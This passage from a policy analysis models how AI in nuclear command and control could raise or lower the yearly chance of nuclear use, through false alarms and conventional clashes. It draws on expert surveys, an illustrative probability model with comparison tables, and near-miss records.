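None of these estimates isolates the risk from AI. The closest comes from the survey by Williams and colleagues, who asked participants to imagine that the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain had agreed on a way to assess the risks of AI in NC3 and had stopped using high-risk models there. The median expert thought this would reduce the chance of 10 million deaths by 20 per cent, and the median superforecaster by 7 per cent. Given the yearly figures in the table, those reductions equal about 0.05 percentage points for experts and 0.003 for superforecasters.

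AI's share of the risk could be larger than these figures, because the policy would leave lower-risk AI in place, would not cover autonomous conventional weapons, and would exclude four nuclear-armed states. It could also be smaller, because participants may have overestimated each policy's effect when they considered it alone. The experts' separate median estimates for the survey's six general policies, multiplied together, give a 65 per cent reduction in risk, but the median expert expected only 50 per cent when asked about all six together.

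### A model with two routes

A simple model can show what such estimates depend on. Every input below is illustrative and does not describe any real system. For the false-alarm route, multiply four numbers:

- **Serious alarms a year:** 2, meaning alarms that reach senior officers.
- **Share that occur during a crisis:** 0.5 per cent. This assumes a 5 per cent chance each year of a crisis between nuclear-armed states, lasting about five weeks, or a tenth of a year.
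- **Chance that officers do not resolve an alarm in time:** 5 per cent.
- **Chance that the leader then launches:** 10 per cent.

The third number comes from a formula that Barrett and colleagues used. If officers take y minutes on average to resolve an alarm and the leader decides after w minutes, the chance that the alarm is still unresolved is e^(−w/y), where e is about 2.718. With 12 minutes to decide and an average of 4 minutes to resolve an alarm, this is e⁻³, or 5 per cent. The yearly chance of a launch on a false alarm is therefore

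2 × 0.005 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.00005, or 0.005 per cent.

The second route starts with fighting between conventional forces. Take the same 5 per cent chance of a crisis, a 30 per cent chance that it leads to a clash, a 10 per cent chance that the clash reaches nuclear forces before commanders stop it, and a 10 per cent chance that a leader then uses nuclear weapons:

0.05 × 0.30 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.00015, or 0.015 per cent.

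For comparison, suppose that in 4 per cent of crises a leader decides to use nuclear weapons without a false alarm or an uncontrolled clash. That adds 0.2 per cent a year, close to the figure implied by the experts' estimate of a 1 per cent chance of a deliberate nuclear attack before 2030. The model would represent delegating launch authority to a machine as a shorter decision time and a higher chance of launch, rather than as a separate factor.

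### Three ways AI could change the result

AI could improve warning, shorten deliberation or do both. In the case where it improves warning, it halves the number of serious alarms and helps officers resolve the rest sooner. In the case where it shortens deliberation, leaders choose a response after 8 minutes instead of 12, trust the warning more, and have less time to stop a clash.

| Input | No new AI | Better warning | Shorter deliberation | Both |
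|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious alarms a year | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Average minutes to resolve an alarm | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Minutes before the leader decides | 12 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Chance of launch after an unresolved alarm | 10% | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Chance that a clash reaches nuclear forces | 10% | 10% | 20% | 20% |

The other inputs stay the same. These are the resulting chances of nuclear use each year:

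| Route | No new AI | Better warning | Shorter deliberation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm | 0.005% | 0.001% | 0.027% | 0.007% |
| Conventional clash | 0.015% | 0.015% | 0.030% | 0.030% |
| Political decision | 0.200% | 0.200% | 0.200% | 0.200% |
| Total | 0.220% | 0.216% | 0.257% | 0.237% |

Better warning software removes more than four-fifths of the false-alarm risk but only about 2 per cent of the total. Shorter deliberation raises the total risk by 17 per cent. When both happen, the false-alarm risk is about 40 per cent higher than without AI, because leaders act before the better software can help.

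The result for better warning may also be too optimistic, because the formula assumes that officers would resolve every false alarm given enough time. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that the formula's assumption about resolution times rests more on mathematical reasoning than on data. If 2 per cent of alarms came from software errors so convincing that nobody could expose them in time, the share left unresolved would rise from 1.8 to 3.8 per cent.

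### Which input matters most?

The chance of a crisis has the largest effect on the total because it multiplies the risk from every route. Raising it from 5 to 6 per cent a year adds 0.044 percentage points, more than the 0.037 points that shorter deliberation adds. Raising it by a quarter would add 0.055 points, more than the 0.045 points from a tenfold rise in the original false-alarm risk.

Automation could therefore have its largest effect by changing how often crises occur, which none of the three cases includes. States might confront each other more often if they feared for their nuclear forces or if their drones kept colliding. The median participant in the survey by Williams and colleagues would not have changed their forecast if missile submarines became easier to detect, which is some evidence against one version of the worry about nuclear forces.

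Of the inputs that software affects directly, the time a leader has to decide has an unusually strong effect on the risk of war from a false alarm. If alarms take an average of 4 minutes to resolve, each 4 minutes lost multiplies the share still unresolved at the time of decision by 2.7. An attack from a nearby submarine could leave no time to resolve the alarm. If one alarm in ten appeared to show such an attack, the unresolved share would rise from 5 to about 14 per cent. In the fault tree, keeping both countries' missile submarines far from each other's coasts reduces the median risk from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent a year, without any new software.

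All these comparisons depend on inputs, some of which are little better than guesses. If each of the four numbers in the false-alarm route could be three times too high or too low, the result could be up to 81 times too high or too low. The original risk could then be anywhere from 0.00006 to 0.4 per cent a year. At the top of that range, false alarms would be a bigger danger than political decisions.

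### Why a crisis changes several inputs at once

The model assumes that alarms are no more common in a crisis than at other times and that officers check them just as well. Barrett and colleagues give reasons to doubt this, quoting Bruce Blair's account of NORAD, in which officers gave roughly equal weight to satellites, radars and political intelligence. A warning from any two of the three could justify high confidence that an attack was under way. In a crisis, political intelligence already supplied one warning, so one false sensor reading might have been enough. NORAD could also treat the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack.

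In a crisis, officers could treat many routine alarms as serious. From 1977 to 1983, American command posts held an average of about 143 conferences a year on possible threats, but no more than two of the more serious threat assessment conferences. If all 143 counted as serious in a crisis, the false-alarm risk in the model would rise from 0.005 to about 0.36 per cent a year. The real increase would be smaller, because officers resolved most of these alarms quickly and a leader might never hear of them. Still, the false-alarm risk looks minor only if peacetime checks also work in a crisis.

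The two routes can also make each other more likely. Jamming or a damaged radar in a conventional clash can produce a false warning just when a leader is most likely to believe it, and AI systems would be most active during the same few weeks of fighting. The table adds the two routes as if they were separate dangers, which probably understates the risk.

Yearly averages also don't show how concentrated the danger is in crises. The false-alarm and clash routes together give a 0.4 per cent chance of nuclear use in each crisis without new AI, and 1.1 per cent with shorter deliberation.

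The model also leaves out launches in calm periods, which account for about half of the risk in Barrett and colleagues' main case. Alarms in the model are about 200 times as common in calm periods as in crises. Calm periods would therefore contribute as much risk as crises if a leader were one two-hundredth as likely to launch in them, a chance of 1 in 2,000 for each unresolved alarm.

### Can near misses supply the missing numbers?

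Lewis and colleagues list 13 cases of near nuclear use between 1962 and 2002, or about one every three years. If each had a 1 per cent chance of ending in nuclear use, the yearly risk was about 0.3 per cent, and if each had a 10 per cent chance, it was about 3 per cent. The chance of all 13 ending without nuclear use would have been 88 per cent at the lower figure and 25 per cent at the higher one, so the fact that none led to nuclear use does little to show which figure is right.

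Secrecy and the choice of criteria also make the count unreliable. Bennett thinks that case studies cannot give precise estimates of the risk, but that a fuller list could help set a lower bound. Even the lower bound would need an assumption about how dangerous each incident was.

Near misses differ so much that an average danger per incident would mean little. Johns Hopkins APL's *Nuclear Deterrence as a Complex System* traces the possible escalations in the Cuban missile crisis to incomplete information, subordinates who acted inappropriately, and missteps. Better software might make information more complete but do nothing to stop subordinates from acting inappropriately. The false alarm of November 1979 is evidence that serious errors happen and that officers could catch one within six minutes.

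People also change their systems after a near miss, as NORAD did in 1980, so past incidents may overstate the risk of similar ones. In the survey by Williams and colleagues, roughly 15 per cent of participants said an accidental nuclear explosion would lower their forecast of a catastrophe, and some thought it would be a wake-up call.

### Any nuclear use or a large exchange?

Automation may change the chance of a single nuclear strike and the chance of a war that kills tens of millions of people by different amounts. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) therefore treats nuclear use and later escalation as separate questions. In the survey by Williams and colleagues, the median expert said that a deliberate nuclear attack before 2030 would make a catastrophe by 2045 four times as likely, which for a typical expert means a rise from 5 to about 20 per cent.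 For a typical superforecaster, the chance would rise from 1 to about 7 per cent. Most participants therefore seem to think that a nuclear war could stop before it killed 10 million people.

A launch on a false alarm is less likely to stay limited than other nuclear use, because the leader is responding to what looks like a major attack. Suppose 80 per cent of such launches lead to a large exchange, compared with 20 per cent of nuclear uses that begin with a clash or a political decision. The model gives a 0.047 per cent yearly chance of a large exchange without new AI and 0.068 per cent with shorter deliberation. That is a 44 per cent rise, while the chance of any nuclear use rises by 17 per cent.

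Most of the extra risk of a large exchange comes from launches on false alarms. If states gave up launch on warning, that part would disappear, and the yearly chance of a large exchange in the case with shorter deliberation would fall to 0.046 per cent. That is slightly lower than in the case with no new AI, where states can still launch on warning.
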